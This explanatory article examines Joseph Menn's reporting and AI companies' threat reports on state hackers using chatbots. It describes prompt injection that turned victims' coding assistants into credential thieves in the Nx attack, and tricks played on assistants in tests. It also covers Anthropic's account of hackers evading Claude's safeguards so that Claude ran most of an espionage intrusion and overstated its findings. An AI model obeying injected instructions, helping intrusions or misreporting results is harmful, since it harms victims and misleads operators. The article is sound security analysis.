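# Joseph Menn's reporting on state-backed hackers and generative AI

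## Joseph Menn and how AI companies catch state hackers

Joseph Menn is an American journalist who covered hacking for The Washington Post from February 2022 until the newspaper laid him off on 4 February 2026. During his last two years there, AI companies began to announce that teams of hackers working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had opened accounts and were asking chatbots for help. Menn reported on some of these announcements and on the wider use of AI in hacking by both criminals and spies.

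Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), AI programs that produce text and computer code on request. Hackers write code and messages all day, so they probably find LLMs useful. The dispute is over uplift, meaning what a tool lets hackers do that they could not do, or could not do as fast or as widely, without it. Because Menn writes news rather than opinion, a judgement about uplift in his articles usually comes from an expert he quotes or a company whose findings he reports, and only sometimes from Menn himself.

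### Menn's career

Menn started out covering police, city hall and courts at the Charlotte Observer, then wrote about the tobacco industry and legal matters for Bloomberg News in its early days. At the Los Angeles Times he covered technology, Disney and News Corp. He began writing about cybersecurity there in 1999, according to SC Media's biographical note *Joseph Menn*. He later covered Silicon Valley for the Financial Times and then spent a decade at Reuters.

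The Post editors who hired Menn listed his Reuters scoops in a note that Talking Biz News published. He had revealed that Microsoft failed to warn email users whose accounts the Chinese army had hacked, that Yahoo was scanning every email for information that US intelligence officials had specified, and that Apple dropped a plan to encrypt iCloud backups fully after the FBI objected. In all three stories, a technology company knew something about a government's activity that its customers did not. AI companies volunteer such information in their announcements, so the reporter has to work out how much it is worth.

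He has also written several books. *Fatal System Error* (2010) follows Barrett Lyon, an American security engineer, and Andy Crocker, a British police investigator, as they pursue online extortionists, and ties Russian intelligence agencies to organized hacking gangs. Cooperation between intelligence agencies and gangs can make it hard to distinguish ordinary criminals from state-backed groups, which are hacking teams that work for a government or take direction from one. *Cult of the Dead Cow* (2019) is a history of an influential American hacking group.

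At the Post, Menn wrote about hacking, surveillance, privacy and disinformation, and he was a co-finalist for the 2024 Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting, according to his publisher's author page, Hachette Book Group's *Joseph Menn*. He lost his job in a mass layoff, as Roush (2026) reported the same day in *Tech reporter Menn among the Washington Post layoffs*. The Post cut a third of its staff that day and eliminated its sports section, several foreign bureaus and its books coverage, Bauder (2026) reported for the Associated Press. CJR's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026) later put the cut at nearly half the newsroom.

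No article by Menn on AI-enabled hacking has surfaced from the ten months since. That is weak evidence that he has written none, because freelance pieces and newsletters are easy to miss.

### His articles on AI and hacking

Three pieces on the subject trace back to Menn, all from his time at the Post:

- February 2024: on the announcement by Microsoft and OpenAI that five state-backed groups had used OpenAI's models.
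- September 2025: The Washington Post's *Artificial intelligence ushers in a golden age of hacking, experts say* (2025), on hackers who turn their victims' own AI tools against them.
- November 2025: Daily Herald's *The US has been cutting cyber defenses as AI boosts attacks*, a reprint, on the decline of federal cyber defences, including job cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead US civilian agency for cyber defence.

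Menn clearly wrote the two articles from 2025. Jewish World Review, a website that republishes columns and news, ran the September article under his byline on 31 October with a new headline, *How hackers are turning their victims' AI against them* (Menn, 2025). The Daily Herald, a newspaper in the Chicago suburbs, ran the November article on the 29th, also under his byline (Menn, 2025). The phrase "golden age of hacking" in the September article's original headline may not be Menn's, because editors usually write headlines and the phrase does not appear in the article's text.

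There is less evidence for the February 2024 entry. Sumability's short digest, *Hackers Leverage AI to Execute More Sophisticated Cyberattacks*, identifies Menn as the Post reporter who "discusses research" by OpenAI and Microsoft, which could describe an article or a broadcast. GigaLaw's *Russia, China Reportedly Using AI Tools to Improve Hacking Abilities* looks like a summary of the Post's article, but it doesn't name the newspaper or Menn.

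No article under Menn's byline has turned up on three other developments from the same period. OpenAI published a further report on misuse in October 2024. Google published one in January 2025 on government-backed hackers who used Gemini, which Fortune (2025) covered a day later. North Korean job fraud, in which workers for the regime get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, also became a large story. The September 2025 article is mostly about criminals and security researchers. Menn's traceable work on state-backed hackers and AI therefore consists of two pieces, 21 months apart, and in the second the AI attack is one item in a longer story about Washington.

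### Where a chatbot fits into a phishing operation

Phishing means tricking someone by message into giving up a password or running harmful software. Spear-phishing is phishing aimed at a chosen person. An invented example shows where a language model could help.

State-backed hackers can use chatbots for reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target before an attack. A group that wants to read the email of naval defence researchers at a think tank might first ask a chatbot which institutes work on the subject, who their specialists are and what those people have published. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, made similar requests. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the group used OpenAI's models to identify experts and organisations concerned with defence in the Asia-Pacific region.

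The group then needs a web page that resembles the think tank's login page and a short script to store whatever visitors type into it. A model can write or correct the code for both, and the request need not look suspicious, because thousands of honest web developers also ask for login pages.

Then the group needs a message, such as a conference invitation, in fluent English and the right professional tone. AI's help with writing it may be the most useful of all for a team working in a foreign language. Three of the five groups in OpenAI's report asked for text that the company thought was suitable for phishing.

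After that, the group no longer uses the chatbot. It sends the invitation from an email account hosted elsewhere. A researcher might type in a password, allowing the group to log in and copy the mail, or might find the invitation odd and delete it. The AI company's records would be the same in both cases.

*Hacking with AI* (2024), an analysis from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), similarly examines what generative AI adds to each phase of an attack. The question of whether AI helps hackers has no single answer if it helps a lot with writing messages but only slightly with breaking into networks.

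Menn mentions zero-days and AI agents in both of his 2025 articles. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. An attacker who has one may not need to fool anybody, and a model that reads code well might help find one. An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a chain of actions, rather than only answering questions. In the think-tank case, an agent could look up the researchers, build the page, send the invitations and try the stolen passwords, with a person stepping in only occasionally.

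### How a company makes a disclosure

A threat report is a company's published account of attackers it has seen. Those relevant here mostly concern attackers using the company's own AI product. OpenAI and Microsoft published theirs together on 14 February 2024. Bob Rotsted, who led cybersecurity threat intelligence at OpenAI, called it "one of the first, if not the first" such disclosures by an AI company (Carrier Management, 2024).

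Catching state hackers starts with linking accounts to a group. A chatbot company sees an email address, a payment method, an internet connection and a stream of questions, none of which directly identifies an intelligence service. Investigators have to match these with traces from earlier attacks. Microsoft was well placed to help because its threat intelligence team already tracked the groups concerned. OpenAI credited "collaboration and information sharing with Microsoft" for the result, but did not explain in its post which traces linked each account to a group.

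Companies that track hacking groups use their own names for them. Microsoft names groups after weather, and the second word indicates the country: Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea. Microsoft's Forest Blizzard is the Russian military intelligence team that CyberScoop calls APT 28 or Fancy Bear. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, says Emerald Sleet "overlaps with" a group named Kimsuky. Names from different companies do not always match one for one, because two companies that have watched different attacks may define a group differently.

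Once investigators have identified an account, they read what its user asked the model. OpenAI said several internal teams do this work, partly by using its own models to follow leads and assess what users were after. The requests are on record, but investigators have to infer their purpose, and careful writers make that clear. OpenAI, for example, described content as "likely for use in phishing campaigns". Forest Blizzard had asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging. Microsoft and OpenAI said the questions "suggest an attempt to acquire in-depth knowledge of satellite capabilities", and CyberScoop went further, saying that such knowledge could conceivably inform attacks on satellite links in Ukraine.

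The company then acts against the accounts. OpenAI closed the ones it had found and listed milder options, such as limiting access to some resources. Closing an account interrupts a government agency's work but does little lasting damage, because the agency can open another. The group also learns that it has been noticed, so investigators lose a chance to keep watching.

Companies' last step is to share and publish what they found. Microsoft's principles, issued alongside the February 2024 report, included notifying others of misuse. OpenAI promised to exchange information with industry partners and to inform the public "when warranted". Later reports describe a similar process. In a threat report published in September, Anthropic (2026) said it disrupted each operation, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and passed intelligence to authorities and other companies where appropriate.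 The report covered activity disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so readers may have learned of some cases up to nine months after Anthropic disrupted them.

The most useful thing a company can publish for other defenders is a list of indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that defenders can use to check for the same attack. OpenAI's February 2024 post contained none. Readers could learn from it that Emerald Sleet had drafted phishing text, but they could not use it to search a mail server for that text or to test whether OpenAI had identified the right group.

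### What a disclosure can and cannot show

A threat report is good evidence of what people typed. If OpenAI states that an account asked for help translating technical papers, the company has the request in its records and little reason to invent it. But a list of requests is not a history of attacks, because the break-in happens on other machines, as in the think-tank case. Microsoft said only that its research had "not identified significant attacks employing the LLMs we monitor closely". An attack could still have succeeded without anyone tracing it back to a chatbot session.

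The phrase "we monitor closely" implies another limit. According to the Associated Press story in Fortune (2024), everything the two companies had detected involved models they owned. If a group used OpenAI's model for translation and a Chinese model for code, the report would mention only the translation. Some models can also be downloaded and run on private machines, where no provider can monitor them. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, saw one attacker switch from a censored model to an uncensored version, which completed the task. Based on its own records, the first model's provider might have counted that as a prevented attack.

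The companies' reports include only the groups that got caught. OpenAI admitted that it would "not be able to stop every instance" of misuse. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many state-backed groups avoid detection, and the companies may not know either. The undetected groups may well be the more skilled ones.

Uplift is even harder to judge from such records, because they don't show what the same hackers would have managed without the models. OpenAI concluded in February 2024 that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks. It based this on earlier tests of GPT-4, run with outside security experts, and described the five groups' activity as consistent with the results. That reasoning is reasonable, but the evidence for small uplift came from the tests, and the account activity only fit with it. Both companies also had a commercial interest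 in the answer, because OpenAI was selling the models and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

Agents loosen one of these limits. When a model runs the commands of an attack itself, the commands and some of their results pass through the provider's systems, so the provider can see at least part of the break-in. Anthropic could therefore report in November 2025 that an espionage campaign run largely by its Claude model had succeeded against some targets. Menn covered the report that month.

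Security firms that protect the victims see the other end of an attack. They can see the fraudulent invitation arrive and the stolen password being used, but they have no access to the chatbot session, if there was one. A well-written phishing email looks the same whether a model or a person with good English wrote it. CrowdStrike, one of the largest such firms, reported that AI was helping government-backed hackers with reconnaissance and phishing messages, but it called AI use by the Iranian group Charming Kitten only "likely", as Cybersecurity Dive noted.

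## The view that chatbots gave state hackers modest help

For 20 months after February 2024, most of the published evidence suggested that chatbots saved government hackers time on research, routine code and correspondence, but that the hackers could have found the same help elsewhere. The AI companies took this view, and the hackers' requests that they published mostly support it.

### The Post's article of 14 February 2024

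Menn probably wrote the Post's article, though no copy with his byline has turned up. The best evidence that he covered the story is a CBS News television segment, *How foreign hackers are using artificial intelligence to create cyberattacks*, in which he discussed the research as a Post technology reporter.

*Microsoft and OpenAI* (2024), from the audiovisual trade association AVIXA, closely resembles GigaLaw's summary. Both open with the claim that Russia, China and other US rivals are using the "newest wave of artificial intelligence" to hack better and find new targets for espionage. Neither summary names Menn, so they may reflect his reporting but cannot be treated as his words.

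GigaLaw called the disclosure the first to link "top-tier government hacking teams with specific uses" of LLMs. This narrow claim seems right. Western security officials had been warning about such misuse since the previous year, but Reuters reporter Satter wrote in *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran* that details had been "thin on the ground".

According to AVIXA's summary, Microsoft said it had found no major AI-powered attacks, but Sherrod DeGrippo, its director of threat intelligence strategy, acknowledged that the company would not necessarily see everything that came of the hackers' research and that blocked users could open new accounts.

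AVIXA also wrote that AI had "elevated the sophistication and scope of cyber-attacks". Microsoft's post contains no such finding. The company had seen no "particularly novel or unique" techniques, and AVIXA may well have added the stronger claim itself.

### What the five groups asked for

Microsoft and OpenAI described the same five groups, and Microsoft's account is longer. The table combines the two accounts and sorts the groups' requests by purpose.

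| Group | Reconnaissance and research | Coding | Phishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest Blizzard (Russia) | Satellite communication protocols, radar imaging | Basic scripts for handling files and selecting data | None |
| Emerald Sleet (North Korea) | Think tanks and experts on North Korea, publicly known software flaws | Basic scripts, help with web technologies | Drafts probably aimed at specialists on the region |
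| Crimson Sandstorm (Iran) | Common ways for malware to escape detection | App and web code, ways to disable antivirus software | An email posing as a development agency, a lure for prominent feminists |
| Charcoal Typhoon (China) | Companies, security tools, software flaws | Writing and debugging scripts, commands for deeper access to a system | Translations and messages, probably to manipulate targets |
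| Salmon Typhoon (China) | Intelligence agencies, notable people, technical papers to translate | Fixing code errors, ways to hide processes on a computer | None |

Much of this is ordinary. Emerald Sleet wanted to understand Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool that had been publicly catalogued since 2022. Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's wide-ranging questions to search engine queries. When the group asked for code that might have had a malicious purpose, the model refused.

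A few requests are harder to dismiss. Crimson Sandstorm wanted code that would evade detection, and Charcoal Typhoon asked about the kind of commands an intruder uses after breaking in. OpenAI's shorter post makes both groups look milder by describing Crimson Sandstorm as "researching common ways malware could evade detection" and leaving out Charcoal Typhoon's interest in deeper access. Neither company reported whether the hackers used the answers or whether the answers worked.

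OpenAI judged that GPT-4 offered hackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could already do with "publicly available, non-AI powered tools". By that standard, a model that explains Follina adds little, because a patient reader could find the explanation online. But gains in speed and reach also count as uplift, and OpenAI's post has no measurements of either.

Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, told Reuters that the hackers had made no breakthroughs that either company could see and were using the technology "like any other user". This is probably the best short statement of the modest view. But other users turn to chatbots to save time, so hackers who use them the same way presumably save time too.

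### How other reporters told it that day

Judging by the two summaries, the Post's article began with Russia and China and stressed that the disclosure was new. Bajak (2024), in the Associated Press article *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, wrote that the activity came "chiefly" from Iran and North Korea and less from Russia and China. The AP's order fits the requests better, because the Iranian and North Korean groups asked for phishing text aimed at particular kinds of people, while Forest Blizzard and Salmon Typhoon mostly did research.

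Bajak also quoted two security experts from outside the two companies, neither of whom disputed that chatbots had so far given hackers only modest help. Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, asked why Microsoft did not build safer models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". Edward Amoroso, a former chief security officer at AT&T, accepted that the threat might not be immediately obvious but predicted that AI would become "one of the most powerful weapons in every nation-state military's offense".

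Reuters led with the hackers and soon turned to Microsoft's new ban on state-backed groups. The ban applied even to groups that had broken no law or terms of service, but it did not cover Microsoft's search engine, Bing. That exception is odd if a chatbot offers little more than a search engine does. Burt defended the ban by calling the technology "both new and incredibly powerful", which differs in tone from "incremental". Satter also quoted a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, who rejected "groundless smears and accusations".

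Axios' *Nation-state hackers are already using AI chatbots* emphasized speed. Its examples matched experts' predictions that AI would help hackers write phishing emails and malware faster. The companies had seen no AI-enabled attacks, which Axios defined as attacks that someone programs a model to carry out on its own. Axios predicted that an AI-enabled cyber war "probably won't be here anytime soon". That prediction looked wrong less than three years later, when the same outlet's *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) described state-backed hackers finding new ways to wage war "at remarkable speed and scale".

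### SweetSpecter and the Gemini report

The modest view held up better over the next year. *SweetSpecter*, an October 2024 case study by OpenAI, describes a suspected China-based group that was both using ChatGPT and trying to hack OpenAI.

In May 2024 an outside source told OpenAI that SweetSpecter was sending phishing emails to its staff. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user with a problem and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the shortcut inside would have seen a document listing ChatGPT error messages while malware called SugarGh0st RAT installed itself in the background. The malware would have let the hackers take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI's filters stopped the emails before they reached staff members' work inboxes.

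OpenAI then examined the internet infrastructure behind the campaign and found ChatGPT accounts using it. Their users had asked how to find systems still vulnerable to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. They had also asked for ways into a well-known carmaker's infrastructure, themes that would interest government employees, and attachment names that filters would not block.

OpenAI concluded that the model gave SweetSpecter nothing it "could not otherwise have obtained from multiple publicly available resources". The case is unusual because OpenAI was also a target, so it could see both the chats and an attack. Even so, OpenAI did not report that ChatGPT had written the emails sent to its staff. The attack's failure is evidence that the filters worked, but it is little evidence of how much the model helped. OpenAI started investigating only after a tip from outside.

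The case study comes from a longer report, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024). By then OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations that year, including propaganda campaigns and hacking. It had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in the hackers' ability to create substantially new malware.

According to giga.law's *Hackers Linked to Foreign Governments Using AI Technology*, Google reported in January 2025 that dozens of groups in more than 20 countries had used Gemini over the previous year. A year earlier, the public knew of five groups from four countries, which had used OpenAI's models. The groups using Gemini wanted much the same help as those five, including writing malicious code, finding publicly known flaws and researching organisations to attack. Fortune summed up the effect as hacking "faster and more efficiently", which is still help with existing work.

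Menn's signed article from autumn 2025 mentions neither SweetSpecter nor Google's findings. Another Post staff reporter, Zakrzewski (2024), wrote the newspaper's October 2024 profile of an OpenAI threat hunter, *This threat hunter chases U.S. foes exploiting AI to sway the election*.

### UTA0388 and the polite invitation

The clearest example of how a chatbot helps hackers, and of the limits of that help, comes from October 2025. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of banned accounts whose activity overlapped with a group that the security firm Volexity calls UTA0388. Another firm, Proofpoint, tracks overlapping activity as UNK_DROPPITCH. In at least one case, phishing messages reportedly came from the email address behind a ChatGPT account. This ties chatbot use to an attack much more firmly than anything the companies published in February 2024.

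The users wrote in Chinese. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI judged that the work fitted the needs of Chinese intelligence.

To write phishing emails, the users would ask ChatGPT for a short, formally polite message from an invented academic, industry contact or conference organiser. They would then refine it by adjusting the tone, swapping in regional terms or adding a reference to a particular institution. They did this in English, Japanese, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan.

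A team would normally need someone who writes good Japanese to approach a Japanese researcher, and someone familiar with Taiwanese usage to approach an engineer in Taiwan, but a single operator with a model can attempt both. OpenAI said the group's advantage lay in fluency, local detail and persistence, and thought the model had probably reduced language errors.

Yet the model's convincing letters contained mistakes unrelated to grammar. The users hadn't checked the sender details, and some signature blocks still had implausible example contact information that a careful recipient might have noticed.

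Users also asked ChatGPT for help writing software that would let them control an infected computer remotely. Details of that work overlapped with GOVERSHELL, malware that Volexity had already reported, so ChatGPT may have helped with the group's main tool. But OpenAI considered the developers competent rather than sophisticated. For example, they discussed fine points of encrypting the malware's traffic but then used a simple fixed key, which a defender could extract from one copy of the malware and use to read the traffic.

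OpenAI's conclusion had barely changed since February 2024. It said the group had sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows" and that the model "did not introduce novel offensive capabilities". No article by Menn on this case has turned up, and the Post had published his autumn article before OpenAI released the findings.

### Small savings and partial records

Saving a little time on each task can still add up to a serious gain. Suppose a team sends ten tailored invitations a week and one recipient in fifty types in a password, so the team steals about ten passwords a year. If a chatbot lets the same people send fifty invitations a week at the same success rate, they steal about fifty passwords a year. If every email uses a familiar trick, OpenAI could still truthfully report that the chatbot gave the team no novel capability.

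The real gains could be much smaller. Faster writing may not help a spy agency much, because someone still has to read the stolen mail, and a larger campaign gives defenders more chances to notice it. Figures on volume would help settle this, but Burt and OpenAI's Bob Rotsted would not tell Reuters how much activity they had seen or how many accounts they had closed. Without those figures, "incremental" describes the kind of help the groups received, but its total effect is unknown.

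Information that is already public can also be enough to do damage. CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial equipment. OpenAI noted that attackers would once have used a search engine to find much of what the group wanted. The group was already known for attacks on water systems, including one in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, and its campaigns often relied on weak or default passwords. OpenAI did not report that the chats led to any attack, but a quicker way to collect default passwords is still useful to a group that uses them to break in.

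DFRLab distinguished two ways generative AI can help attackers. It can help less skilled attackers get started or scale up, and it can make sophisticated ones, such as state-backed groups, more capable. OpenAI's reassurances about state hackers mostly concern capability, but UTA0388 seems to have gained scale, using one playbook in several languages.

The other weakness is that each company can see only how its own product is used. UTA0388's operators used ChatGPT to explore how DeepSeek, a Chinese model, might automate mass phishing by gathering addresses from web pages and writing to each target about something likely to interest them. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), adversaries in the cases OpenAI had found typically planned with ChatGPT and then turned to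 other models to carry out the work. OpenAI's verdict therefore covers the planning better than what came afterwards.

Volexity may have seen more from the victims' side. In the WBUR radio interview *How AI is changing hacking* (2025), the firm's president, Steven Adair, discussed its discovery of Chinese-backed hackers using AI to automate hacking campaigns. WBUR's description of the interview does not name UTA0388, so it cannot confirm that the group carried out its DeepSeek plan, but it suggests that some Chinese-backed hackers had used AI for more than improving the wording of emails. By then, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* had described a model that carried out most of the intrusion itself, a use that OpenAI's findings about phishing drafts and scripts did not address.

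## The view that AI now does much of the attack

Menn was writing about AI that carries out attacks, rather than advising the attackers, two months before Anthropic published its findings on the espionage campaign. His September 2025 article is mainly about criminals and security researchers and names no government as an attacker. But in several of the cases it describes, an AI program did some of the stealing, whereas in February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft had reported that AI gave attackers only limited help.

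### Hijacked assistants and a flaw-finding contest

The main case in Menn's article is an August 2025 attack on users of Nx, a widely used platform for managing code. Unknown hackers published poisoned programs that looked like official Nx software, and hundreds of thousands of people downloaded them. The hackers wanted passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, as in many earlier attacks of this kind. They assumed that many victims had AI coding assistants from Google, Anthropic or other companies, often with wide access to the machine. The malicious code therefore prompted those assistants to find the data. More than 1,000 machines sent information back.

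Menn wrote that the attack combined old techniques with manipulation of AI "for what may be the first time". Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, called it the first such hijacking "that I know of". He was also concerned that the attackers could have done something else instead, such as changing source code. The article gives no figure for how much of what was stolen the assistants found, so it's hard to tell what they added.

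Other cases were tests or demonstrations. While testing a client's defences, Dave Brauchler of NCC Group tricked the client's coding assistant into handing over databases and code. "We have never been this foolish with security," he told Menn. At the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, someone showed that hidden text in an email could make Google's Gemini produce a false warning about a compromised account, with the attacker's phone number.

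Alex Delamotte, a threat researcher at SentinelOne, thought it unfair that companies were pushing AI into "every single product when it introduces new risks". Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, predicted that AI would be "the new insider threat" in 2026, borrowing a term for employees who abuse their access.

All four work for companies that sell security products or services and benefit when customers worry. Brauchler had carried out the attack he described, and Plate was commenting on a real one, but Meyers made a forecast without data to support it. Menn quoted nobody who thought the danger was exaggerated, and he, rather than an expert, called many of the new techniques "stunningly powerful".

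His evidence on zero-days came from a contest that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held in August. Seven teams had built programs that search for software flaws on their own. The programs found 18 zero-days in 54 million lines of open-source code, and the teams worked to patch them. Officials said that hackers around the world were developing similar systems. The contest couldn't confirm that, but it showed that the method worked, and attackers could use it too.

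Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) adds to Menn's examples. It cites a September report by the security firm Check Point on hackers who used a tool called HexStrike-AI to create agents that could scan networks, break into them and stay there.

### The "ransomware campaign"

One criminal case in the September article comes close to an attack run entirely by AI. Menn wrote that Anthropic had found a ransomware campaign "run by someone using AI to do everything", from finding vulnerable systems to suggesting a reasonable ransom.

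The case comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report*, published in August 2025. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for weak entry points, gathered passwords, analysed stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

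Menn's summary is right about the range of tasks but wrong on one detail, the use of ransomware. Ransomware normally encrypts a victim's files, whereas this criminal stole data and threatened to publish it. "Everything" is also too strong, because the criminal gave Claude a file of preferred methods, and Anthropic wrote in November that humans had remained "very much in the loop".

Menn added that the criminal "did not even have to be a very good coder". That description better fits another case in the August report, in which a seller based in Britain offered working ransomware for $400 to $1,200 but apparently could not write encryption code without Claude. NBC News' *Criminals, good guys and foreign spies* is more cautious about beginners, concluding that AI had not turned complete novices into experts but was making skilled hackers "better and faster".

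Menn left out the August report's most relevant finding about state hackers. Anthropic had found that a Chinese hacker or group used Claude for nine months in a campaign against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The work covered 12 of the 14 kinds of activity in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. They appeared to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. Claude mostly gave advice and wrote code, so it did more than draft phishing emails but did not run the attack.

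### What Anthropic found in the espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the larger campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. It had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, was responsible. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers evaded Claude's safeguards long enough to launch the campaign.

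The group built a control program that assigned work to several copies of Claude Code and tracked the results. The table gives Anthropic's account of which work the model did and which work people did.

| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the organisations |
| Surveying networks | Mapped systems and looked for valuable databases | Reviewed the findings |
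| Breaking in | Found and tested weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them | Approved the attack |
| Going deeper | Collected passwords and tried them on other systems | Approved access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Extracted it and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented stolen passwords and progress | Nothing |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In a shorter summary, Anthropic put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign.

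Anthropic based the percentage on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish a calculation. The figure seems to leave out much of the preparation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the control program and that building it was the hardest part.

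Anthropic also misstated Claude's speed at first, writing in its summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". That is still faster than a person can type commands, but the original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more.

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress a more useful measure in December. His written testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), contains a preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team. If that is roughly right, AI greatly increased how much the operator could do, even if a competent hacker could have taken each step without it.

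Despite the automation, Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, and Graham said that most attempts had failed. Claude often overstated its findings. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that these errors might explain the low success rate. Good defences could also explain it, and Anthropic did not say why the attempts failed.

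### Menn's four sentences

Menn covered the campaign in four sentences of his November article on US cyber defences. He wrote that Anthropic said Chinese government-backed hackers had used Claude to create agents that "ran most of an advanced and successful espionage campaign".

The word "most" matches the company's figures. It is also more accurate than "fully automated cyberattack", the phrase that Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) used for the case. Klein told CyberScoop that the attack was "not fully automatic".

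The word "advanced" fairly reflects Anthropic's description of the operation as "highly sophisticated", though the sophistication lay in the automation. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers also use, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

"Successful" is the weakest word in Menn's description, because the hackers broke into only a handful of about 30 targets. There is some support for his wording. A spy agency may be very pleased with one good source, Anthropic said the hackers had got into "major technology corporations and government agencies", and Graham also called the campaign successful. But Menn followed the word with a list of all four kinds of target, so a reader could easily conclude that the hackers had also broken into banks and chemical companies, which Anthropic did not name among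 the confirmed successes. "Partly successful" would have been more accurate.

Menn gave readers reason to be careful by reporting that China denied involvement in what he called "the alleged hack" and that the relevant US agencies did not comment. His readers could therefore tell that Anthropic was the only source for the story and that no US agency had publicly backed it up.

Menn left out the number of targets, the small number of successes and the model's false results. He also omitted the experts who doubted the report, although some had published their criticisms well before his article appeared. He could not cover everything in four sentences, but including the success rate would have changed the impression the passage gave.

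He also wrote that the report had prompted a House committee to "summon" Anthropic's chief executive. The House Committee on Homeland Security announced in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) that it was requesting testimony from company representatives, and called the operation "partially autonomous". Graham testified for Anthropic.

The article's next paragraph is better evidence of Menn's own view, because he attributed its claims to no one else. He wrote that AI makes it easier for spies to find new vulnerabilities by analysing vast amounts of code, and that its speed lets ordinary criminals try to hack more people at once. The DARPA contest is reasonable support for the first claim, and one criminal's extortion of 17 organisations is reasonable support for the second. Menn had also introduced the Anthropic case, in his own voice, as an example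 of "a new order of threats".

### The dispute over Anthropic's report

Much of the criticism was about missing evidence. Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise that other organisations could search for. Murray pointed out that CISA and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign. Volexity's October report on UTA0388 also included indicators, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

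Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That helped those organisations, but a small company or an independent researcher still had to take Anthropic's word. Indicators might have been less useful than usual here, because the fingerprint of a common open-source tool also appears in legitimate security tests, but the internet addresses the hackers had used would still have helped. Anthropic has since changed its practice, and its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes indicators for several cases.

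Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things" that defenders could already detect. Other researchers argued that AI agents did not automate attacks much better than hacking tools that had existed for decades, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Anthropic itself reported that the tools were ordinary, but argued that a model could now choose among them, run them and interpret the results with little supervision.

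Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, pointed out a gap in that argument: "We still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI", as opposed to tasks that standard tools could have done. Anthropic's answer is its estimate of a ten-person team, but outsiders cannot check that estimate without knowing how the company made it.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic did have a commercial interest. Its report recommended AI for cyber defence, which it sells, and Graham used the case in Congress to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. But LeCun had an interest too, because Meta had released open models of its own. It was also embarrassing for Anthropic to admit that spies had used its product to break into government agencies,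 and it would have had little reason to mention Claude's false results if it only wanted to advertise Claude's abilities.

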